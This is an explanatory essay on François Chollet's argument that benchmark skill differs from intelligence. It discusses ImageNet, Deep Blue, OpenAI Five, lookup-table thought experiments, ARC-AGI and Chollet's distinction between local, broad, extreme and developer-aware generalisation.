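# Chollet's critique of benchmarks and the case for measuring generalisation to unknown unknowns

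## Benchmarks, skill and the question Chollet raised

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that benchmark scores measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system's skill at particular tasks, while intelligence lies in how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Researchers have mostly judged AI systems by their skill at tasks such as playing chess, naming the object in a photograph or answering exam questions. Chollet proposed testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers had met before, and he published a first test of that kind with the paper. That test grew into the ARC-AGI series. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, all four leading AI laboratories now report ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompany their models.

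### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote, the data usually come in two parts. Developers fit their system to the training data, which are examples with the right answers. They then count how often it answers correctly on the test data, which are examples of the same kind that they kept out of training. This split stops a system from scoring well just by memorising its examples. A program that memorised every training photograph and its label would make no mistakes on those photographs but would be useless on any others.

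The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that crowdworkers labelled by hand in more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 an annual competition used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that every team trained on the same images and faced the same held-out test set, which made rival methods directly comparable on a larger scale than ever before. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. The winner in 2010 had an error of 28.2%. AlexNet reduced the error to 16.4% in 2012, and ResNet reached 3.57% in 2015, below a trained human's error of roughly 5%. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the contest.

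People changed how they built AI systems during those seven years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what researchers can conclude from benchmark scores, puts AlexNet's lead over its competitors at about 11 percentage points and describes the contest as central to the shift to deep learning. Researchers also adopted new training techniques, such as dropout and batch normalisation, because they raised ImageNet scores.

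Chollet criticises benchmarks but also credits them with much of the field's progress, and his reasons are practical. The test set is the same for every team, and it stays fixed, so anyone can reproduce a result. Running it again costs little, and the format suits almost any task with known answers. Other ways of judging a system lack some of these advantages. Human judges are expensive and subjective. Mathematical analysis of a program's code works only where someone can describe the whole problem exactly. Matches between players suit games, but the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo points out in *AI Evaluation* (2014) that the result depends on the opponents, which makes one year's contest hard to compare with the next.

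Benchmark scores have limits even as measures of skill at a particular task. In 2019 researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, with new pictures. The models kept their order, but their accuracy changed. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI systems tests made for people, takes this as evidence that benchmarks reliably rank models trained on the same data across related tasks. The accuracy figure applies only to the particular test set, and a comparison with human performance on one set may not hold on another.

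### Networks, language models and adaptation

AlexNet was a neural network, as is nearly every leading AI system built since. A neural network receives its input, such as an image or a text, as a list of numbers and passes the list through a chain of layers. "Deep" learning is named for the number of layers. Each layer does a simple calculation that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, developers run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and have a program adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the blog of his software library Keras, Chollet compares the layers to the movements of someone uncrumpling a ball of paper. Each movement is simple, but together they undo a complicated shape.

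A large language model is a neural network for text, typically with billions of weights. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. It needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answers. From 2019 to 2024, the dominant approach to building more capable AI was to scale up pretraining. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how benchmark scores kept rising as developers added data and computing power, with no further change to the design.

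Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so answering a user's question doesn't change the model. Chollet considered this a serious shortcoming. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he complained that a model used this way "is not actually learning anything on the fly".

Two developments have since changed the situation. One is the reasoning model, a language model trained further to work through a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, announced in late 2024, made reasoning models widely known. According to Chollet, whom Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, o3 searches at test time through many possible chains of thought, each a sort of program in ordinary language, presumably guided by an evaluator model.

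The other development is further training during the test. Jack Cole, a competitor in the early ARC contests, started with a small language model that he had trained on millions of generated puzzles. For each test puzzle, he trained a separate copy a little more before it answered. His system reached 35%. Chollet told Patel that such a model gets 1 or 2% without the extra step. Test-time adaptation is the general name for any reasoning, search or further training that a system does while it works on a test task. Reasoning models appeared five years after Chollet's 2019 paper, and several of the later disputes about his argument are about how much difference those models made.

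### Two old ideas of intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper begins with the complaint that AI researchers had never agreed on what they meant by intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had condensed some 70 definitions into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet finds two ideas in this definition. Achieving goals is a matter of skill at particular tasks, while doing so in a wide range of environments, some of which nobody listed beforehand, requires an ability to learn.

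Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave the skill view its standard wording in 1968, when he described the field as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Behind this was a picture of the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs, which Minsky later set out in *The Society of Mind* (1986). On that picture, researchers build an intelligent machine by writing human skills down as rules and human knowledge as databases, and they test it by seeing whether it does the tasks. Learning played little part in this approach, and Chollet notes that until the mid-1980s AI textbooks often omitted the subject altogether.

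Chollet contrasts Minsky's view with a definition he credits to John McCarthy, another founder of AI, as paraphrased by Hernández-Orallo: AI aims to build machines that can handle tasks that are new to them and that they "have not been prepared for beforehand". The attribution is a little loose. McCarthy's own wording, which Hernández-Orallo's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation* (2022), date to 2007, refers only to "making intelligent machines". Hernández-Orallo offered the sentence about unseen tasks as a step "beyond McCarthy's definition", so "McCarthy's view" is best read as the name of a tradition. McCarthy did argue for generality when few others in AI did, though he expected it to come from better stores of knowledge. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine might acquire skills much as a child does.

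The choice between these ideas decides what counts as progress. Hernández-Orallo observes that AI had done very well by Minsky's standard, since machines had overtaken people at calculation in the nineteenth century and at chess in the 1990s. AI seemed to have made much less progress by McCarthy's standard, but he was more troubled that nobody had a good way to measure it. People disagreed about whether machines had become more intelligent over fifty years or only gained computing power, and none of the usual tests could show who was right. He concluded that specialised systems should be tested on tasks and general systems on abilities.

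Current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, show the same disagreement. One popular definition is a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which is close to Minsky's view. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects this as a measure of intelligence and defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. In a 2025 talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

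The goal Chollet shares with McCarthy is often paired with John Locke's view of the mind as a blank slate. By the late 2010s, the modern form of this view was a neural network that starts with random weights and learns everything from its training data. But Chollet thinks this view and the view of the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs are both probably wrong about human beings, who rely heavily on both innate capacities and learning.

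Psychologists had drawn a similar distinction long before, and Raymond Cattell introduced the terms crystallised and fluid intelligence in 1943. Crystallised intelligence is what a person has built up through learning and experience, such as vocabulary, general knowledge and practised methods. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason through a new problem where that prior learning is little help, such as finding the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern of shapes. Chollet matches crystallised intelligence to the skill view and fluid intelligence to the learning view. In people, skill is decent evidence of the ability to learn, since no one is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it. Chollet asks whether the same inference holds for a machine.

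### The paper and the tests that came from it

Chollet had helped build the technology he was criticising. He was born in France in 1989 and trained as an engineer in Paris. In 2015 he released Keras, a widely used library for programming neural networks, and joined Google. He also wrote a popular textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. His own list of publications includes a 2016 paper, on which he was second author, about using neural networks to pick out the premises that an automated theorem prover needs.

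Chollet developed the argument in his writing over about two years. In *The limitations of deep learning* he already distinguished "local generalization", which handles only inputs very close to the training data, from the "extreme generalization" of people, who adapt to radically new situations from little or no data. In his example, a neural network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn the right settings for a moon landing, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few attempts. He also wrote in the post that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a description of a software product into working code. That forecast has failed, since coding agents now do this routinely, although they are much more than the single pass from input to output that he was describing.

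By 2019 Chollet had a more pressing reason to write. DeepMind had built systems that beat top players at Go and had moved on to the video game StarCraft, OpenAI had built one that beat top players at Dota 2, and publicity presented such matches as steps towards general intelligence. Chollet thought the matches tested only skill and had almost nothing to do with generality. He also believed that definitions and benchmarks influence the direction of research more than almost anything else, so a field with the wrong measure would pursue the wrong goals. Earlier surveys, including Hernández-Orallo's, had proposed better ways to evaluate AI, but he thought researchers had largely ignored them. He wanted a definition precise enough to serve as a target, and a test to go with it.

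Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He argues that a high score on a task known in advance does not show that a system is intelligent, because its developers can raise the score with built-in knowledge or training data. A test of intelligence should therefore use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and should account for how much knowledge and practice the system brought to them.

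He published a set of small visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. He expected existing methods to have trouble with it, and the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. Chollet left Google later that year, and he and Knoop then founded an AI laboratory, Ndea. ARC Prize became a non-profit foundation and released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and replaced the puzzles with games that have no instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, leading AI systems scored below 1% on the games in March 2026. On September 3, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% when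 run with software that let it carry its own notes forward as it played.

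## Why a high score on a known task need not show intelligence

Chollet's argument against judging machines by their skill applies to any task that developers know about before they build or train a system, such as chess, a particular video game or a published exam.

1. Developers who know a task in advance can give a system high skill at it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enough training data.
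2. A system can gain skill in either way without being able to handle new tasks.
3. Intelligence is the ability to handle new tasks by learning the skills they require.
4. A high score on a task known in advance therefore does not, on its own, show that a system is intelligent.

A system with a high score may be intelligent, and Chollet grants this of machines that learn from data, but he argues that an unintelligent system could have earned the same score. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, treats this as a matter of logic. General ability would lead to success on a test, but so would a method that works only on that test. Inferring general ability from success alone therefore commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like seeing a wet street and concluding that it must have rained.

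People do infer rain from wet streets, though, and are usually right, because few other things wet a whole street. Inferring a cause from its result is sensible when other causes are unlikely. How much a score shows therefore depends on how easily a system could have earned it without general ability. This is very hard for a person, but Chollet thinks it is often easy for a machine whose developers have enough knowledge or data.

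### The process and its product

A strong human chess player had to learn the game, and Chollet reasons that the same ability to learn would have let them acquire many other skills. A person is so unlikely to play well without this ability that observers can ignore the possibility.

Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its product, such as a program written to play chess. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ-test puzzle and writes the method as a program. The program can then solve puzzles of that type, perhaps faster than the engineer. But the engineer did the thinking, and could do the same for many other puzzles that the program cannot solve. Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

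A human chess player has both the skill and the intelligence that produced it, so evidence of one is evidence of the other. When an engineer writes a chess program, the program has the skill but the engineer supplied the intelligence, so a test of the program measures only the skill. Few people would dispute this for the simplest programs. If an engineer writes a chatbot by listing questions users might ask and an answer to each, nobody expects it to answer a question outside the list, however good the listed answers are.

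Tests made for people depend on scores and intelligence going together. Roitblat points out that an intelligence test relies on the assumption that its taker has a human mind and measures how much of a certain ability that mind has, while for a machine the open question is whether it has the ability at all. In one of his examples, the number of words a child knows has some relation to the child's general intelligence, which is why early testers counted them, but a language model's designers decide its vocabulary. In another, he cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and language models train on far more practice material than a student could get through in that time.

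The distinction is less clear for a system that learns, because a training procedure is itself a process that produces skills, and some procedures work for many tasks. Chollet accepts this and treats the procedure as the candidate for intelligence and the finished game-playing network as one of its products. The network's score at its own game therefore does not show how widely the procedure works or how much data it needs.

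### Buying skill with built-in knowledge

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill, and the older way is to put their own understanding of a task into the program. An early example involved intelligence tests. In 1964 Bert Green proposed giving such tests to machines, and around the same time Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved geometric analogy questions. In these questions, the solver is given a figure A, an altered version of it, B, and a third figure, C, and must choose which of several other figures relates to C as B relates to A. According to Chollet, Evans solved the abstract form of the problem himself and wrote his solution into the program. ANALOGY could answer questions that Evans had not seen, but only of a type he had studied.

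Designers of intelligence tests assume that people do not practise for them. A developer can break that assumption just by reading the test. Chollet notes that other programmers have since done much as Evans did, and concludes that in such cases the developers, rather than any AI, are solving the test problems.

It was once natural to expect that a program able to beat the best chess players would have to reproduce much of human thought. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated in about 1949 that a program would have to examine some 10^120 games to play perfectly, which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes as more than the number of atoms in the known universe. The Computer History Museum recounts that early computers were far too slow to succeed by trying every possibility, so researchers turned to human knowledge and rules of thumb to narrow the choice. According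 to Roitblat, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence.

Chollet's main example of this expectation is an essay by the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell (1973), who worried that experiments in psychology were not adding up to a theory of the mind. Newell suggested, among other things, that researchers take a single complex task and explain all of it. He offered chess, which in people involves reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Chollet reads into this a hope that progress on chess would bring progress on those broad abilities. His criticism fits the wider belief about chess better than it fits this essay, and it is a little unfair to Newell, who was proposing to study how people learn and play the game. Newell said that another task would do as well,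 and he conceded that "no task is universal". He also suggested building a single program that would perform many different experimental tasks, or take a whole intelligence test.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a great deal of chess knowledge, which people supplied. It chose its moves by search. From the current position, it generated the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on for about twelve moves, counting each side's separately, and it followed some lines much deeper. It scored the position at the end of each line, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would always choose the move that was best for itself.

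Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine's chips recognised about 8,000 features of a chess position, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated judgements about king safety, and that each feature had a value. The team created and tuned most of these features and values by hand. One feature gave a rook blocked by a pawn about half the credit of an unblocked rook if the pawn was in a position to capture. They consider this feature critical in the second game of the match. Four grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions. For other openings, the machine used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, in which a move counted for more if strong players had chosen it often.

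An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by four points to two in 1996. Campbell and colleagues decided its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on its evaluation features and their values, partly to correct specific faults they had noticed in its games. Computing power also mattered. The 1997 machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, while Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second.

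Because of this search, Deep Blue could play well in positions its makers had never seen, so it did more than record their opinions. But it could do this only within chess as they had described it. The circuits that generated moves formed an eight-by-eight grid, like a chessboard, and nobody could add a new feature to the finished chips. Chollet says that researchers had learned to build a chess machine, but that neither the machine nor what they had learned carried over to anything except similar board games. People can use general abilities to learn chess, but Deep Blue reached the same skill without such abilities, by a method people cannot use.

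### Buying skill with training data

A developer who does not understand a task well enough to write a solution may still be able to supply examples of it. Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table, a program that stores situations with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and returns its action.

In a simple game, the player slides a paddle left or right to catch a falling ball. A program could play it by looking up each action in a table of stored cases. If only the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle matter, and each case covers a tenth of the range of each position, the table needs 10 × 10 = 100 cases to have a suitable action for every situation. A more realistic version might add the ball's height, its horizontal and vertical speeds, and the paddle's speed. With six features, the table needs 10⁶ cases, or a million,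 which a computer can easily produce by simulating the game. With enough cases, the program would play well even in situations that the table doesn't store exactly.

The table generalises, but only across the small gaps between stored cases. How far it generalises depends on its rule for deciding which situations are alike, and adding cases does not change that rule. If someone reverses the controls, so that the command for left moves the paddle right, every situation still matches the same stored case as before, but the action stored there is now wrong, however many cases the table holds. A person would miss a few balls, realise what had happened and start pressing the other way, while the table's developer would have to produce the data again.

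Chollet says that a table like this could solve any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, including any video game. That is true only in principle, because each added feature multiplies the number of cases by ten, so twenty features would take a hundred billion billion cases.

Chollet's real example of skill gained from large amounts of data is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base, and each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. OpenAI (2019) trained Five mainly by having it play against itself, for the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months. It lost to professional teams at the game's 2018 world championship, when it had about 10,000 years of practice. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. OpenAI attributed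 the improvement to using eight times as much computing power for training, which at that stage meant training for longer.

The developers supplied some of the skill by the older method of writing rules by hand. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that such rules decided, among other things, the order in which the heroes bought their items. The developers also restricted the game so that OpenAI Five could play with and against only 17 of the 117 heroes (Chollet says 16 of more than 100). When an update to Dota 2 changed one hero's abilities, OpenAI removed that hero from the set. The company also tried training with as many as 25 heroes. Five's play with the added heroes reached about the level of the top 5% of human players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. Chollet observes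 that a strong human player can play at a high level with an unfamiliar hero on the first attempt.

An exhibition in 2018 had already shown how narrow the system's skill could be, when Five lost the one game in which the audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for it. In the same report OpenAI called the results a step towards AI systems that can handle "the complexity and uncertainty of the real world", a claim that Chollet quotes and disputes.

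A few days after Five beat the champions, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against it for four days. Chollet writes that players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. The results only partly support this. Berner and colleagues count 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, and Five won 99.4% of the games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of them, sometimes before play had properly begun, but Five also won about 99% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The winners were mostly very good players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that there were 115 of them and that 63% held the game's highest rank.

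One team beat Five reliably. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) attributes ten of the 42 losses to it and reports that only three other teams won three or more games in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team won its ten consecutive games. Its players avoided group fights, where Five was strong, and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They escaped using invisibility, which Five handled poorly. They also bought items suited to destroying buildings, and Five was slow to defend the building that decides the game. Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied that nobody had found the sort of easy trick that defeats ordinary game bots. That seems right, but the same plan worked ten times in a row against a system with 45,000 years of practice, which suggests a gap in what it had learned.

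OpenAI Five did not behave entirely like a lookup table. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside humans without further training, which surprised its developers. This was useful generalisation, though within the same game. OpenAI also used the same training software to teach a robot hand to turn a block, which is evidence that the training process had some generality. But the Dota network had learned nothing about blocks, and the robot hand needed a large amount of simulated practice of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its methods required more experience than is practical outside a game or simulation.

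The amount of data also shows that Five was not an ordinary table. It received about 16,000 values at every step and acted seven or eight times per second of game time, so 45,000 years of play comes to roughly ten trillion steps. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, ten trillion cases would fill a table for only thirteen features. Many of the 16,000 values would have been redundant or unimportant at any given moment, but Five still can't have succeeded by covering the game evenly. Training must have given it a much better way of grouping similar situations than a simple table has. If the comparison with a table holds at all, it holds for situations outside the groups that the training data supported.

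For some tasks, developers cannot easily produce skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet cites a study of self-driving cars in which 30 million training situations were too few for a network to learn to drive by plain imitation. An unsolved research problem is a stronger case because, although everyone may know the problem in advance, no developer has the answer to build in or can produce examples of it. Developers can still train a system on related problems, so solving it would not prove general intelligence, but it would be much stronger evidence than a win at Dota 2.

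### Whether trained networks resemble the lookup table

The four-step argument would hold even if no neural network worked like a lookup table. It requires only that a system could score highly without being able to handle new tasks, and a lookup table is enough to show that. Chollet also makes the stronger claim that the deep learning models of 2019 were conceptually similar to the table. He thinks they could therefore reach any level of skill where training examples were close together, but could not go far beyond those examples.

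Chollet presents this claim as his reading of the evidence at the time. He allows that later methods based on deep learning might generalise better. To show that they did, researchers would have to measure how much built-in knowledge and data a system needs to learn new tasks. Another victory over human players would not be enough, since developers could also have achieved it by supplying more built-in knowledge or training data.

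In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems can reproduce and interpolate their training data but have trouble recombining familiar parts in new ways. They attribute this to the design of the networks and think more data and computing power will not fix it. They cite a finding that language models specialised in mathematics could solve competition problems but failed when a question chained two primary-school problems together. They also cite SCAN, a test in which networks learned simple commands and then did badly on new combinations of them.

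These failures are real, but they are failures of particular models, and SCAN dates from 2018. Eponon and colleagues also cite large models' persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra's result on the ARC-AGI-3 games, some months after their paper, weakens that point. Their argument about design also doesn't establish how well a given network will do, since they accept that a network may behave systematically even though nothing in its design guarantees it. Only experiments that vary the training data and then test the system on something new can show how much of a score is due to that data.

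### Testing on more tasks

If one known task shows too little about a system's intelligence, an obvious remedy is to test the system on many. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described AI as advancing largely by tackling one task after another. He treated the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing problems and acquiring knowledge, as an almost separate dimension of the field's history. One might expect a test with enough different tasks to measure those shared functions, because no single trick would work on all of them.

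By 2019 researchers had built several benchmarks that each contain many tasks. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE combine a range of language tasks into one score, and the Arcade Learning Environment does something similar with Atari games. Chollet welcomes this trend and thinks these benchmarks are useful, but he objects that developers still know every task in advance. They can train a system on each task, build in knowledge that suits the task, or draw on knowledge from pretraining. For a long time researchers even tested game-playing systems on the same data they had trained them on.

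Adding more known tasks to a benchmark makes a high score take more work, but it does not solve the problem, because a developer can still build a lookup table for each task. If each game takes a million stored cases, fifty games take fifty tables and fifty million cases in all. The combined system would do well across the whole benchmark, but it would have no stored cases for a fifty-first game and no other way to play it.

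Psychologists also use collections of tasks to test people, and this works for two reasons that may not apply to machines. The people taking the test have not practised the tasks, or at least testers assume they haven't. People who do well on some tests also tend to do well on quite different ones, so a good score is a sign of other abilities. Roitblat argues that this does not hold for a system trained on the material of a test, which can do well on it without having the other qualities that usually go with a good score in a person.

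Testing a system on a wide range of tasks helps somewhat. Separate solutions for every task become harder to build as the list grows, and a single system that does well on all of them may have found something the tasks have in common. The benchmark score alone doesn't show whether training on varied tasks improves performance on new ones, which has to be tested by experiment. Two contests that Chollet mentions with approval, the Animal-AI Olympics and the General Video Game AI competition, addressed the problem more directly by scoring systems on tasks or games they had not seen before.

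### The charge of moving the goalposts

Many AI researchers have heard this kind of argument before and distrust it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it was not really thinking. People call this the AI effect. For example, researchers had treated chess as a central problem of AI for decades, but the broadcaster KQED described the chess computer Deep Blue as "less a marvel of Artificial Intelligence than of engineering".

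Chollet replies that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. Deep Blue's builders used their intelligence to make a machine that plays chess, and declining to call that machine intelligent does not diminish their achievement. On his view, no single task could have been enough to show intelligence, unless the task was to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks.

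This is a good answer for someone who held that view from the start. It is weaker for those who predicted that a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess. Their prediction was wrong, and they ought to admit that before proposing another game. Chollet has an advantage because he stated in 2019 what would show intelligence, and his standard does not name a task that a developer could prepare for.

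The complaint is stronger against the tests that followed. ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, and says it wants to highlight the remaining gap. Such a series will keep showing a gap as long as its designers can find such tasks, however much AI systems improve. ARC Prize can answer that its definition of intelligence has stayed the same while the tests have changed. But the failure of current systems on a new test doesn't show that the test measures intelligence as defined, so each new test needs its own evidence that it does.

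### Whether users need more than skill

Another objection is that the argument, even if correct, doesn't matter in practice. A hospital that buys a program to find tumours in scans has no reason to care whether it could also learn chess, or whether its skill came from clever engineers or a huge collection of images. Defining AGI by economically valuable work reflects much the same view, and even ARC Prize, which rejects that definition as a measure of intelligence, calls it a useful goal.

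Chollet accepts that skill at a task is "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" when the whole goal is to handle the task as first specified. Deep Blue's shortcuts are no defect for a company that wants only a chess machine. Chollet's argument concerns what a high score shows about intelligence.

The concession covers few cases, because the benchmark and the job are rarely the same task. Chollet gives an example from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where the winning models are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem behind it. Jobs also change in ways the specification doesn't cover. He names self-driving cars, household robots and personal assistants as products that have to deal with situations their makers did not plan for. These products need the ability to adapt as well as the skill, and a score on the original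 task is weak evidence of that ability.

Developers can keep a system skilled at a changing task by retraining it, provided they notice each change and retrain the system before it matters. OpenAI did this with Five. Its engineers modified the system more than twenty times in ten months and continued the training each time, and Berner and colleagues report that they switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against the world champions. Many users would be happy with a product kept up to date in this way. The engineers could retrain Five in time because its matches were scheduled, but a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar hazard has to deal with it immediately, before anyone can retrain it.

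## Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and what the developer knew

Chollet defines generalisation informally as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. This does not specify how different they must be or to whom they must be new. A photograph of an unfamiliar dog and a strange hazard on a motorway may both be new to a computer, but only the hazard is likely to surprise its engineers. Chollet therefore distinguishes degrees of generalisation and separates what the system has encountered from what its developer has.

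### The degrees of generalisation

| Degree | What the system can handle | Kind of unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only what someone has fully worked out in advance | None | Tic-tac-toe by checking every game |
| Local | New cases of one task, or of a well-defined set of tasks | Known unknowns | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, without further human help | Unknown unknowns within the category | Driving on any road |
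| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in any domain within a wide scope | Unknown unknowns across an unknown range of domains | Human beings |

Local generalisation, which Chollet also calls robustness, requires a dense sample of examples. The developer of a cat-and-dog classifier can't know which photographs people will submit, but knows they will show cats and dogs and can collect enough examples to cover the usual variation. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, includes situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. In extreme generalisation, the new tasks share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's only examples of this ability are people and possibly other intelligent species, and he reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of human experience.

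He describes the history of AI as a slow climb up this scale. Early programs built from hand-written rules mostly did not generalise, and machine learning brought local generalisation. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

The degrees of generalisation are best read as rough labels, because the scale combines breadth with surprise, and these can vary independently. If someone reverses the controls of a simple video game, the change may be completely unforeseen even though the system still has only one narrow task. Handling that change would not count as local generalisation, which covers new cases of an expected kind, or as broad generalisation, which requires a whole category of tasks.

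### What the system has met and what its developer has met

System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, regardless of what its developer knew. Machine-learning researchers usually measure it by the error on data kept out of training. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

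A program can show system-centric generalisation without showing developer-aware generalisation. Suppose a tester reverses the controls in the ball-and-paddle game, and the program misses twice, swaps its commands and plays well from then on. The program had never encountered reversed controls, so it has shown system-centric generalisation. But suppose the developer had heard about the test and added a rule to swap left and right if the paddle twice moves the wrong way. The developer had already solved the problem, so the program has not shown developer-aware generalisation. If nobody had thought of reversed controls, and the program had worked out the swap by some general method of learning what its commands do, the same play would have shown both kinds of generalisation.

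An observer who sees only the game cannot tell these cases apart, because developer-aware generalisation depends on how a program came about as well as on what it does. Chollet notes that developer-aware generalisation is the same as system-centric generalisation if the developer counts as part of the system. He also applies the idea to people, with evolution roughly in the developer's place. People adapt quickly to situations that are new to them, including situations that no human met while the species was evolving.

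Later writers sometimes lose the distinction. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) explain developer-aware generalisation by pointing out that ARC's test tasks differ from any training data. That would be enough for system-centric generalisation, but developer-aware generalisation also requires that the developer has not met the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, is closer to Chollet's meaning in requiring that nobody be able to prepare for any of the tasks in advance.

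### Hard cases

A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so it has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A program that has worked through all of them will never meet a new one. Chollet says that a sorting program does not generalise at all if someone has proved it correct, because the proof already covers every list, even though there are infinitely many lists of whole numbers. By the informal definition, the program does seem to generalise, since it will receive lists that nobody has ever written down. Generalisation in Chollet's sense requires uncertainty, meaning information that neither the system nor its creator could have had in advance.

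Chess fits this rule awkwardly. The game's own rules are fully known, so in principle nothing is uncertain, but Deep Blue could not work through every possible game, and its estimates of unfamiliar positions might have been wrong. It seems reasonable to call this local generalisation, though the uncertainty came from limited computing power rather than missing information.

Researchers use the video game CoinRun to test learning systems on levels the systems have not played. Chollet classes this as a test of only local generalisation, since one program generates both the practice levels and the test levels. Developers have that program and can make as many practice levels as they want. To test for broader generalisation, he suggests that someone else write variants of a game with different rules and keep them from the developers.

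Chollet gives a car that can drive itself anywhere, with no person ready to take over, as an example of broad generalisation. But most driving is routine, so a car could complete many trips by local generalisation alone. Engineers can also add each strange incident to the training data, after which similar incidents are known unknowns. A long record of safe trips is therefore evidence of broad generalisation only if the trips included real surprises and the car dealt with them by itself.

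Chollet's other example is a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a robot enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Chollet's own argument undermines this example, because the test is famous and a developer could train a robot in thousands of simulated kitchens with every common type of coffee maker. Another ordinary kitchen would then be much like another level of CoinRun. The robot would show broad generalisation only if the kitchen held something its developer had not allowed for, or if nobody had prepared the robot to make coffee.

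A language model trained on much of the web is harder to classify than any of these, because nobody can list the tasks it was exposed to in training. Its developers have not read most of the training data, so it may include tasks that are new to them. The definition covers this case by requiring a task to be new to both the system and its developers, but in practice nobody can check. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of the contents of standard test datasets from Kaggle. They worked at Kaggle, which runs the competitions they recommend, but the problem they describe is general, and a model's good exam score may reflect only exposure to similar exams.

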